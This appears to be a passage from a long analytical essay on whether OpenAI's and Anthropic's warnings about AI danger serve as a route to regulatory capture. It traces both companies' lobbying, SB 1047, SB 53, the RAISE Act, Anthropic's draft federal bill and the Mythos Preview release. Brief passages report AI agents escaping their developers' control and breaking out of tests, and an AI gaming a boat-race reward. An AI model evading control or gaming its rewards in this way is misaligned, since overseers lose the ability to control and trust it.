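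Several of these critics had stakes too. Meta published its models, Stability AI's business depended on doing so, and Ng ran a fund that invested in AI start-ups. Whittaker's nonprofit had no obvious stake in which companies succeeded. The critics' interests are a reason to check their argument. If the companies raised the alarm to get binding rules, as the critics argued, they should have welcomed such rules when legislators proposed them.

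### An older worry

The usual reply to the critics is that the worry came first. Altman wrote the sentence that Blumenthal later read to him in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced. This timing counts in his favour, but less than it appears to, because by May 2015 he was proposing to Elon Musk that they start a laboratory to compete with Google. Hinton and Bengio support the reply less, since both began to worry late. But the argument itself goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion".

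The leaders of the technology companies that gained most from the AI boom have mostly dismissed the danger, which is some evidence against the claim that talk of extinction is good for the industry. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not worried about human-level AI arriving soon, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped.

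This shows that alarm was not a plan of the whole industry. It shows less about OpenAI, because in its early years OpenAI had more to gain from alarm than Microsoft did. It needed researchers and investors, and it had few customers to scare off. Altman's tone also changed as the company grew. In November 2023 he said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct", and in a September 2024 essay the drawback he spelled out was disruption to labour markets. This could be a sincere change of mind, or he may have dropped a sales pitch he no longer needed. His requests to legislators are better evidence, because they had to be specific.

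### The paper for Brussels

The first of them came before the testimony, in September 2022, when OpenAI gave EU officials a white paper two months before it launched ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) published the white paper in TIME with the article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The draft AI Act placed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and legislators were deciding how to treat general-purpose systems, which people can use for almost anything. OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," though it accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways.

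One draft exempted a provider whose instructions ruled out high-risk uses, but withdrew the exemption if the provider had good reason to think people might misuse the system. OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It had a point, since a provider that never studied misuse would have no reason to expect any. OpenAI proposed exempting a provider that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed how people might misuse the system and took reasonable measures against it. It also opposed a clause that would have made a system high-risk if the text it generated could pass for a person's, and asked that changes made for safety not trigger a new official assessment.

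What OpenAI said in private did contradict what it said in public, but less than TIME's headline suggests. OpenAI was writing about GPT-3, and eight months later Altman told the Senate much the same thing, that current models did not need a licence. But the exemption would have covered all general-purpose systems, including the more powerful ones that OpenAI intended to build. OpenAI's proposed wording also left the provider to judge its own precautions, whereas in Washington Altman asked for independent auditors. International Business Times quotes Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summing up the paper's message as "trust us to self-regulate". A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for its comments.

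Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* concludes that the lobbying succeeded, because the text EU legislators approved in 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. But Microsoft and Google had argued for the same outcome with far larger lobbying operations. The text also created separate, lighter duties for makers of "foundation models", a category OpenAI had encouraged. Those duties grew, and the final Act requires developers of the most powerful models to do extra testing and report incidents.

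### SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, the first serious attempt in the United States to impose legal duties on frontier developers. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train, as well as costly modifications of those models. Probably no model then on sale was large enough to be covered. A start-up that spent $20 million on training its own model would have had no duties under the bill.

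A developer above the threshold had to write and follow a safety plan, protect the model from theft and keep the ability to shut it down. Before release it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage, and it had to take reasonable care to prevent that harm. Outside auditors would check its compliance every year from 2026. It had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and could not punish employees who reported dangers. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could sue for damages and a penalty. The penalty could be up to 10 percent of the computing cost of training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offence.

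The bill was milder than what Altman had proposed to the Senate, because no agency would have issued licences or approved models before release. It also aimed at the handful of companies that he had said should face the pressure. But OpenAI opposed it. On 21 August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should regulate the risks of frontier models because they concerned national security. Wiener answered that Kwon had not criticised any provision of the bill, and that leaving California would not exempt a company because the bill applied to any developer doing business there.

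Kwon's preference for federal law was consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency in his testimony. But Congress was not close to creating one, so the practical alternative to SB 1047 was no binding rule. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI over safety, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed.

In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies that caused a catastrophe, rather than enforce detailed safety standards beforehand, and to drop a planned regulatory office. Legislators made some of these changes in August. In a second letter, sent on the same day as Kwon's, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said he was not certain.

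Some of the bill's supporters thought the first letter had gutted it, and Anthropic obtained changes that would have made the law less burdensome for it. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both warned of extinction and expected to train models that the bill covered. If financial interest determined what companies tell legislators, the two should have taken the same side. Anthropic's lukewarm approval was at least more consistent with its public warnings than OpenAI's opposition was with its own.

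Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill, as did LeCun, Ng and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Its supporters included Hinton, Bengio, more than a hundred current and former employees of AI developers, and Musk, whose company xAI the bill would have covered. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. Opponents pointed out that the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tested AI systems for safety and might win business from the law. He gave up his shares in the company.

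The bill passed the Assembly by roughly three to one, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill regulated models by size, which might give the public a false sense of security because small specialised models could be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to any threshold that spares small companies, as Altman had wanted.

The capture theory fits this case poorly, because the developers with the most to gain from a barrier against small rivals mostly opposed the bill, as did the advocates of those rivals. It is possible, as a defender of the theory could argue, that OpenAI wanted a licence, which can exclude competitors, and not liability, which only costs money. But the theory is hard to refute if support for one rule and opposition to the next are treated as equally good evidence of capture.

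### From pre-emption to mandatory rules

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. Donald Trump had returned to office promising to remove obstacles to AI, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model close to the best American ones. OpenAI proposed that companies co-operate voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for exemption from state laws on frontier models. It counted 781 state AI bills that year.

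In 2023 OpenAI wanted federal rules and an agency to enforce them. It later wanted the federal government to override state rules and rely on voluntary co-operation instead. This was a much clearer break with the testimony than the letter on SB 1047, because OpenAI still preferred federal to state oversight but no longer wanted mandatory rules.

Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) said that "OpenAI is not a normal company and never will be", but he spoke much as the head of a normal company would. Fortune (2025) called his message "worlds away" from his earlier appearance and quoted his advice to "keep doing the things that have worked for so long". When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to adopt a heavy-handed prior-approval system like the EU's, Altman said it would be disastrous. The question was loaded, and the hearing,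 called "Winning the AI Race", was not about catastrophe. Still, Altman had proposed licensing, which is a form of prior approval, two years earlier.

In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Governor Newsom that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety, and asked him to imagine how the Space Race would have gone if Californian regulations had delayed the transistor. In September, Newsom signed SB 53, a less strict successor to SB 1047.

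By the following summer OpenAI was treating state laws as useful. In June its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework that would build on them. In July its head of global affairs called this "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He meant that states agree on similar safeguards first and Congress follows. In August the company asked California to add requirements to SB 53. An expert cited by Fortune (2026) suspected that preventing a catastrophe was only part of the intention.

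OpenAI's fullest call for regulation came on 9 September 2026, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. The rules would require common tests, independent assessment, stronger security and reports of serious incidents, and would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. He also wanted governments to agree on when development must slow or stop. He endorsed four California bills, on independent assessors, AI auditors, children's chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. Kwon had argued in 2024 that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government, but Lehane wanted states to "fill the vacuum"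 until it acted.

Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked OpenAI's call to incidents in which some of its agents had gone rogue. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* noted that the proposal was similar to rules the EU had just agreed to scale back.

| Date | What OpenAI said publicly about the danger | What it asked of governments |
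|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Powerful AI needs oversight "beyond industry alone" | EU: exempt general-purpose systems whose makers take reasonable precautions |
| May 2023 | AI "can go quite wrong"; Altman signs the extinction statement | Congress: licences, compulsory tests and independent audits for the most capable models |
| August–September 2024 | Altman's essay dwells on benefits and mentions upheaval in jobs | California: leave frontier safety to the federal government |
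| March 2025 | The United States may lose its lead to China | White House: voluntary co-operation, and relief from state laws |
| May 2025 | Keep doing what has worked | Congress: no system of prior approval |
| August 2025 | A patchwork of laws could slow innovation | California: bring state rules into line with national and global ones |
| September 2026 | AI may speed up its own development and calls for "extreme caution" | Congress: mandatory rules for a few large laboratories; states to act meanwhile |

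### Capture, avoidance or changed circumstances

If OpenAI had raised the alarm to obtain a protective licence, we would expect it to have kept asking for one. The licence would have been worth more in 2025 than in 2023, because DeepSeek had shown how quickly a challenger could catch up and OpenAI had more revenue to protect. Instead, Altman rejected prior approval, and Lehane's 2026 proposal does not revive the licensing agency. The 2023 and 2026 proposals also exempted small companies, which a protective licence would be meant to keep out of the market.

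A company that simply wanted to avoid regulation would favour rules in general but object to each one that might bind it, and this describes OpenAI's conduct from 2022 to 2025 rather well. Its proposals were strictest where legislation was remote, as in the Senate in 2023, and weakest where legislators were about to vote. It rarely had to deny that AI was dangerous, because it could usually argue that some other government should deal with the danger.

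A wish to avoid regulation explains OpenAI's lobbying in 2026 less easily. A company risks little by asking Congress for a law that Congress seems unlikely to pass. But OpenAI's support for the four Californian bills was more than a gesture, because they had already passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 at that stage. OpenAI may also have expected regulation and decided that it would do better by helping to write it, as DuPont apparently did with the ozone treaty. According to Lehane, OpenAI had already tightened its monitoring and required its most capable model to pass an alignment test before wider internal use. These precautions take time and money, and a national law would impose similar burdens on its rivals. Those rivals would be other giants such as Google and Meta, not start-ups, so the advantage would be different from the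 one LeCun and Ng described.

The most charitable explanation for OpenAI's shifts is that circumstances changed, and this explains its 2026 position fairly well. Models had become much more capable, and OpenAI's own agents had broken out of their tests. Changing its policy in response was less suspicious than ignoring those developments would have been. The change of government and the arrival of DeepSeek may explain some of the shift in 2025, but they cannot explain the letter against SB 1047, which came before both. OpenAI did not claim in 2024 that the danger had shrunk since Altman signed the extinction statement, and its models had improved in the meantime.

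A wish to avoid regulation therefore seems to explain OpenAI's conduct up to 2025 best, and an attempt to capture regulators through alarm seems to explain it worst. It is not yet clear whether OpenAI's position in 2026 reflects a real change of mind or an attempt to bind competitors, and the company may well have had both motives. Lehane wrote that OpenAI expects to support federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even if the details are not what it would have chosen. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which was a bill of that kind. If Congress produces another, OpenAI's response will be better evidence of its intentions than its call for legislation.

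## Anthropic and the charge of regulatory capture, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has drawn criticism for supporting rules that legislators went on to pass, whereas OpenAI's critics could point to rules it had asked for and later opposed. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening politicians into regulations that hurt start-ups.

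### What Sacks alleged

Sacks was answering Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had helped write the GPT-2 announcement. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but when we turn it on, Clark wrote, we find "a real and mysterious creature". He gave more modest evidence than this image suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had just launched, sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool, and AI systems had begun to write parts of the software used to train their successors. The essay does not mention extinction. eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025) quotes it as accusing people of "pretending that AI cannot threaten humanity", but the essay does not contain those words.

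Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Parts of the essay help his case. Clark wanted people in AI to take their worries to a much wider public, and he wrote that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He called Sonnet 4.5 excellent at coding just before describing what frightened him about it, so the passage works as both a warning and an advertisement. But he also recalled a blog post that he and Dario Amodei had published in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. It described a program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead circled in flames, repeatedly hitting the same targets,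 because that scored more points. Anthropic was not founded until 2021, so the worry cannot have come from its interests.

The charge could hold even if Clark is sincere. Anthropic already tests its models and writes safety reports, so new rules would cost it little, while a smaller rival would have to hire lawyers and testers. Over time the government would deal with fewer developers, and those developers would advise it on the next set of rules. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, similarly argues that more regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

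The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his post. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense" and that Sacks noted Amodei had not denied it himself. Second-hand reports of a private remark are weak evidence either way. Sacks had a better argument about what a regulator would do. He wrote that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize" and called such a regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China carried on without them.

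The accusers had money at stake too, Sacks as a venture capitalist and Baker as an investor who feared that hostility to AI was making business harder for AI companies. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported an AI-powered cyberattack, Yann LeCun repeated the charge he had made in 2023. According to Fortune (2025), he told Senator Chris Murphy, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," and said their aim was to restrict open-source models. He still worked for Meta, which had released such models. Anthropic's stake was larger than any of theirs. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, its revenue was running at about $65 billion a year by August, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

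Baker's complaint is also hard to reconcile with the charge of capture. If Amodei's warnings turn the public against data centres, they also hurt Anthropic, which needs data centres as much as anybody. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports Amodei's answer that people had distrusted technology companies for decades and that no executive's warnings were the main cause.

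### The replies

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing". In the interviews and posts collected in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had backed California's SB 53 only because Congress was slow. He compared the law to labels on food and medicine. He thought simple rules with an exemption for start-ups could prevent the kind of harsher regulation that followed nuclear accidents. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53 before it passed.

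In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) added that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He also argued that Anthropic had no reason to hurt start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. This argument is convincing for start-ups that build products on Claude, but Anthropic's interest in the health of start-ups that train rivals to Claude is much less obvious.

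In August 2026, Amodei went further, writing on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below its threshold, which readers can check against the text of the law.

### What the laws require

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. Anthropic published a framework for a federal law in June 2026 and by October was circulating a draft bill based on it. The table draws on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The size of company covered by Anthropic's proposal comes from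 the June framework, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and in Quartz (2026). The other details of the proposal come from accounts of the draft bill.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | Anthropic's federal proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations used in training | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁵ |
| Size at which the full duties apply | revenue over $500 million | revenue over $500 million | revenue over $500 million | AI revenue over $500 million, or AI research spending over $1 billion |
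| Harm that counts as catastrophic | over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | same | same | same figures, but the risk must be imminent before a court can block a model |
| Compulsory outside checks | none | none | yearly audit from 2028 | periodic review by registered evaluators |
| Takes effect | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | not introduced in Congress |

The state laws require a large developer to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also report serious incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states.

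Amodei's "completely" is an overstatement. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earns less than $500 million still has duties under SB 53. It must publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, though these could fit on a page. It must also report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not punish safety staff who report dangers. But the state can fine only large developers for breaking these rules, and the law does not apply to developers below the computing threshold, who are the great majority.

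Anthropic was not solely responsible for sparing small companies. According to the California State Assembly, legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 and removed a requirement for independent audits to meet opponents' objections. An earlier text from the New York State Senate shows that New York's original bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, regardless of revenue. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the governor and legislative leaders agreed to replace that test with the revenue threshold. Even before the change, Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) concluded that neither state's law was aimed at small developers.

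Sacks's phrase "regulatory frenzy" also fits these three laws poorly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as so similar that they amount to a national standard. The Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Start-ups and their investors have plenty of lobbyists, so a law that threatened small companies would probably have drawn more than five votes against it. This weakens the objection, which a capture theorist might raise, that easy passage is what successful capture looks like.

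### What compliance would cost

Nobody has published a careful estimate of compliance costs for any of these laws. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the free-market think tank AEI, calls such forecasts notoriously unreliable and tries asking chatbots instead. The machine-written *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis* estimates 2,100 to 2,800 hours of work in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 hours a year after that. It deserves very little weight because it deals with the original bill, no one has verified it, and it is published on the website of Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot.

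At $200 an hour, the estimated 2,800 hours would cost roughly $560,000. That is about 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and less than a thousandth of 1 percent for Anthropic. If the estimate is ten times too low, the smaller company would pay about 1.1 percent. An Illinois audit might add about $3 million a year (an invented figure), or another 0.6 percent of the smaller company's revenue. These costs would not keep out a company that can afford to train a frontier model. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about a 2025 draft of the bill, reports that a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars.

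Even so, Sacks is right that the cost falls more heavily on smaller companies. If a developer with $500 million in annual revenue pays the same amount as Anthropic, which takes in $65 billion a year, it gives up 130 times as large a share of its revenue. The fines have the same defect. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeated violations.

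Anthropic also gave up little by supporting SB 53, so its endorsement is weak evidence that it believes its own warnings. In the endorsement, Anthropic said that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices. This also meant that Anthropic gained little over those rivals, except some assurance that they could not quietly drop the practices.

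### Who could be shut out

A company just above the threshold has the strongest case for complaint. If its revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million, it takes on the full set of duties for the following year. A start-up controlled by a large company reaches the threshold sooner, because the laws count affiliates' revenue together. In New York and Illinois, a large developer must also file a statement of who owns and runs it, and pay a share of the regulator's costs, before it may operate a frontier model there. New York's fee provision describes the shares as "pro rata" but doesn't specify in proportion to what. An equal division would be hardest on the smallest company. This is registration, however, and no official decides whether the model is good enough. Sacks's image of models queuing for approval does not describe any of the three laws.

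The state laws neither exempt makers of open models nor single them out. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, which is impossible once other people have copies. SB 53 has no such rule, and its security provisions concern unreleased models. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used, so a start-up that adapts someone else's open model would seem not to be covered. The wording is not entirely clear, because the computing power counted for a model includes the original training run.

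Anthropic's own proposals give the critics more evidence. Under the state laws, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no sales is exempt from most of the duties. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This makes sense for safety, because a model is no less dangerous when its maker has yet to sell anything. But well-funded newcomers are also the most likely to catch up with Anthropic, so on this point its proposal is less favorable to challengers than the state laws it supported.

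Open models would also be more exposed than closed ones under the kind of federal law Anthropic wants. A court could halt a model that runs on its developer's servers and later allow it back. Halting an open model after its release does little good, so officials with doubts about one would have reason to act before then. Amodei says he wants to "leave room" for open models while dealing with their particular risks, but how much room they would have depends on details that nobody has settled.

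Amodei mentioned in passing that he supported Demis Hassabis's suggestion for a body like FINRA, the private organisation that registers and disciplines American stockbrokers. This may be the idea most open to capture. FINRA's members pay for it, and a firm cannot deal with the public without joining. If the leading developers funded and advised a similar body for AI, and it could refuse to approve a model, it would have the control over entry that Stigler expected every industry to want. It might still work well, since developers know the most about their models, but Sacks's objections apply much more strongly to it than to SB 53. They also apply to some extent to compulsory testing before release, which Amodei supports for frontier models.

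Chinese developers, several of which publish open models, have the most to lose from Anthropic's policies. Amodei argues that selling advanced American chips to China is the real threat to American leadership in AI. A ban on those sales, unlike the state laws, would directly hurt Anthropic's foreign competitors. Anthropic has at least given something up here, because it also refuses to sell its services to companies under Chinese control, which it says costs it significant revenue.

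### Money in politics

Both sides of this dispute have also sought influence through large political contributions, which cost far more than raising alarm. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. It was responding to Leading the Future, a political committee that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and wants one light national framework in place of state laws. The committee's backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who gave his own money.

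Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, as its first target. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The choice shows what the committee's donors wanted to discourage. The race is much weaker evidence about whether alarm wins votes, because voters in a Manhattan primary care about many issues besides AI.

Anthropic's wealth makes it hard to tell whether its warnings have given it influence. Politicians would listen to a company worth nearly $1 trillion anyway, as they listen to Nvidia and Meta, which don't predict disasters. Anthropic has had some successes. In 2025 it lobbied Congress against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Its lobbying irritated the White House, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). The Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1,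 but one company's lobbying does not produce a majority like that, and many other organisations had also opposed it.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes a House draft that also uses SB 53's revenue and harm thresholds. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. If that is right, Anthropic has considerable influence, since it could delay a bill that the Senate's majority leader wanted, but it does not welcome every rule that its warnings make possible.

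### Trouble with the Trump administration

Anthropic's dealings with the executive branch went much worse. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage. Seven months earlier, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

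The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) traces that dispute to Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military uses of Claude. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. A milder version of the dispute had begun by 2025, when contractors for the FBI and the Secret Service ran into Anthropic's ban on domestic surveillance. Anthropic defended its position on weapons on safety grounds, saying that current models are too unreliable for the job. It was telling an important customer that its product wasn't good enough, which is hardly the boast that critics hear in its other warnings.

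The refusal hurt Anthropic, which could have avoided the harm by giving way, so it is fairly good evidence that the company meant what it said about surveillance and weapons. It does not show that Anthropic is equally sincere about extinction, or right about it.

The restriction of June 2026 was more closely connected to Anthropic's warnings. On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to two models, including Fable 5, because of American export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Kahn describes the measure as a restriction on foreign access. An unnamed official told Politico that "you can't tell everyone that your product might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay out of it. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy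 the world’ doomerism backfired on America* quotes the remark with some satisfaction and points out that Anthropic had itself lobbied for export controls on chips.

One official's comment doesn't prove what caused the decision, which even the Examiner's article calls inexplicable. But the reasoning follows naturally from the company's own comparisons, and a government that accepts them may decide to govern AI abruptly. In January 2026 Amodei likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The journalist Derek Thompson later asked Clark why private companies should be allowed to build such a thing at all. Clark answered that AI was like a factory that makes cars and scooters as well as nuclear weapons, and that society had to decide how to govern the factory.

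Anthropic's revenue in May was running at about $47 billion a year, or nearly $130 million a day. If the suspension stopped a tenth of that daily revenue for 19 days, it cost the company about $245 million, roughly twelve times what it had given to Public First Action. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real figure, and many customers could presumably use older models instead. Still, a company can lose control of its product when officials take its warnings at face value.

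Relations had improved by 29 September, when Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord followed a summer in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control, so it was partly a response to the risks that Anthropic had warned about. But it gave Anthropic no visible advantage, since Meta and Nvidia signed it too, and neither had built its reputation on alarm. It was also voluntary, and so much weaker than the binding federal law that Anthropic said it wanted.

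### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic was by then working on its own AI safety bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the draft, which Politico revealed on 16 October 2026. The draft would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and undergo review by independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to report it within 72 hours.

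Zeteo attacked the bill from the left, arguing that it would permit a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. This misreads the threshold, which determines when the government may block a model. The bill would replace state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, but nothing in the accounts of it suggests that victims could no longer sue. Still, the threshold is very high. No AI incident that companies had disclosed by then came close to it, and a risk must be both foreseeable and imminent to count.

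The draft also seems weaker than the framework Anthropic proposed in June. The framework listed four kinds of catastrophic risk, but the draft lets the government block a model over only three: biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. It leaves out AI that speeds up its own development. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says that overriding state laws contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep their authority "absent a strong federal law". That statement allows a strong federal law to override the states, but TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes a stricter condition Anthropic had set, that Congress should do so only with a law "at least as strong as the framework". The draft probably doesn't meet that condition.

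The clearest sign of self-interest in Anthropic's draft bill is its rules on who may stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to allow it. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would forbid every other agency and official to halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. That would apparently rule out a repeat of what happened to Fable 5. One can defend the clause on principle, and the Institute for Law & AI took the June episode as proof that the government needed a transparent and lawful procedure for such cases. Charlie Bullock of the institute called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would also let the government halt dangerous models. The clause would not keep competitors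 out of the market, and it would protect OpenAI and Google from sudden intervention as well as it would protect Anthropic.

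## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic gave its best-known warning about one of its own products on 7 April 2026, when it announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and declined to put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that the model was so good at finding software flaws that the consequences could be severe if people who meant harm gained such abilities. Unlike OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2, this one rested mostly on claims that outsiders could check.

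The announcement contained three claims, any of which could be true without the others, but critics and defenders have often argued as though all three had to be accepted or rejected together. Anthropic said that the model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It implied that no other model could yet do the same. It also said, in effect, that keeping the model from the public for a while would reduce harm.

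### What Anthropic announced, and on what terms

Anthropic said that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described a few that the makers had since fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

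For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a written description of the flaw. Nobody can recover the description from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the description existed in April. This works well when a developer has a good reason not to publish, but it doesn't show that the flaw is real.

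Eleven organisations joined Anthropic in Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model defensively. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and several security vendors. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. On 2 June it offered access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

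Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to sell equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block dangerous uses. By June it was selling a related model, Fable 5, but researchers complained that its safeguards made it useless for security work. In October it let security professionals apply to use its newest models with fewer restrictions, at one of three levels of access.

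### The sceptics and their stakes

Sam Altman of OpenAI called the launch "fear-based marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared it to announcing "we have built a bomb" and then offering to sell you a shelter for $100 million. In fact, $100 million was the value of the usage that Anthropic was giving away, although participants would have to pay once it ran out. Altman offered no evidence about the model, and he ran Anthropic's main competitor, which had a comparable model on sale by the end of the month. He had also made a frightening comparison himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that he had likened the building of superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project. OpenAI soon restricted access to its own cyber tools too.

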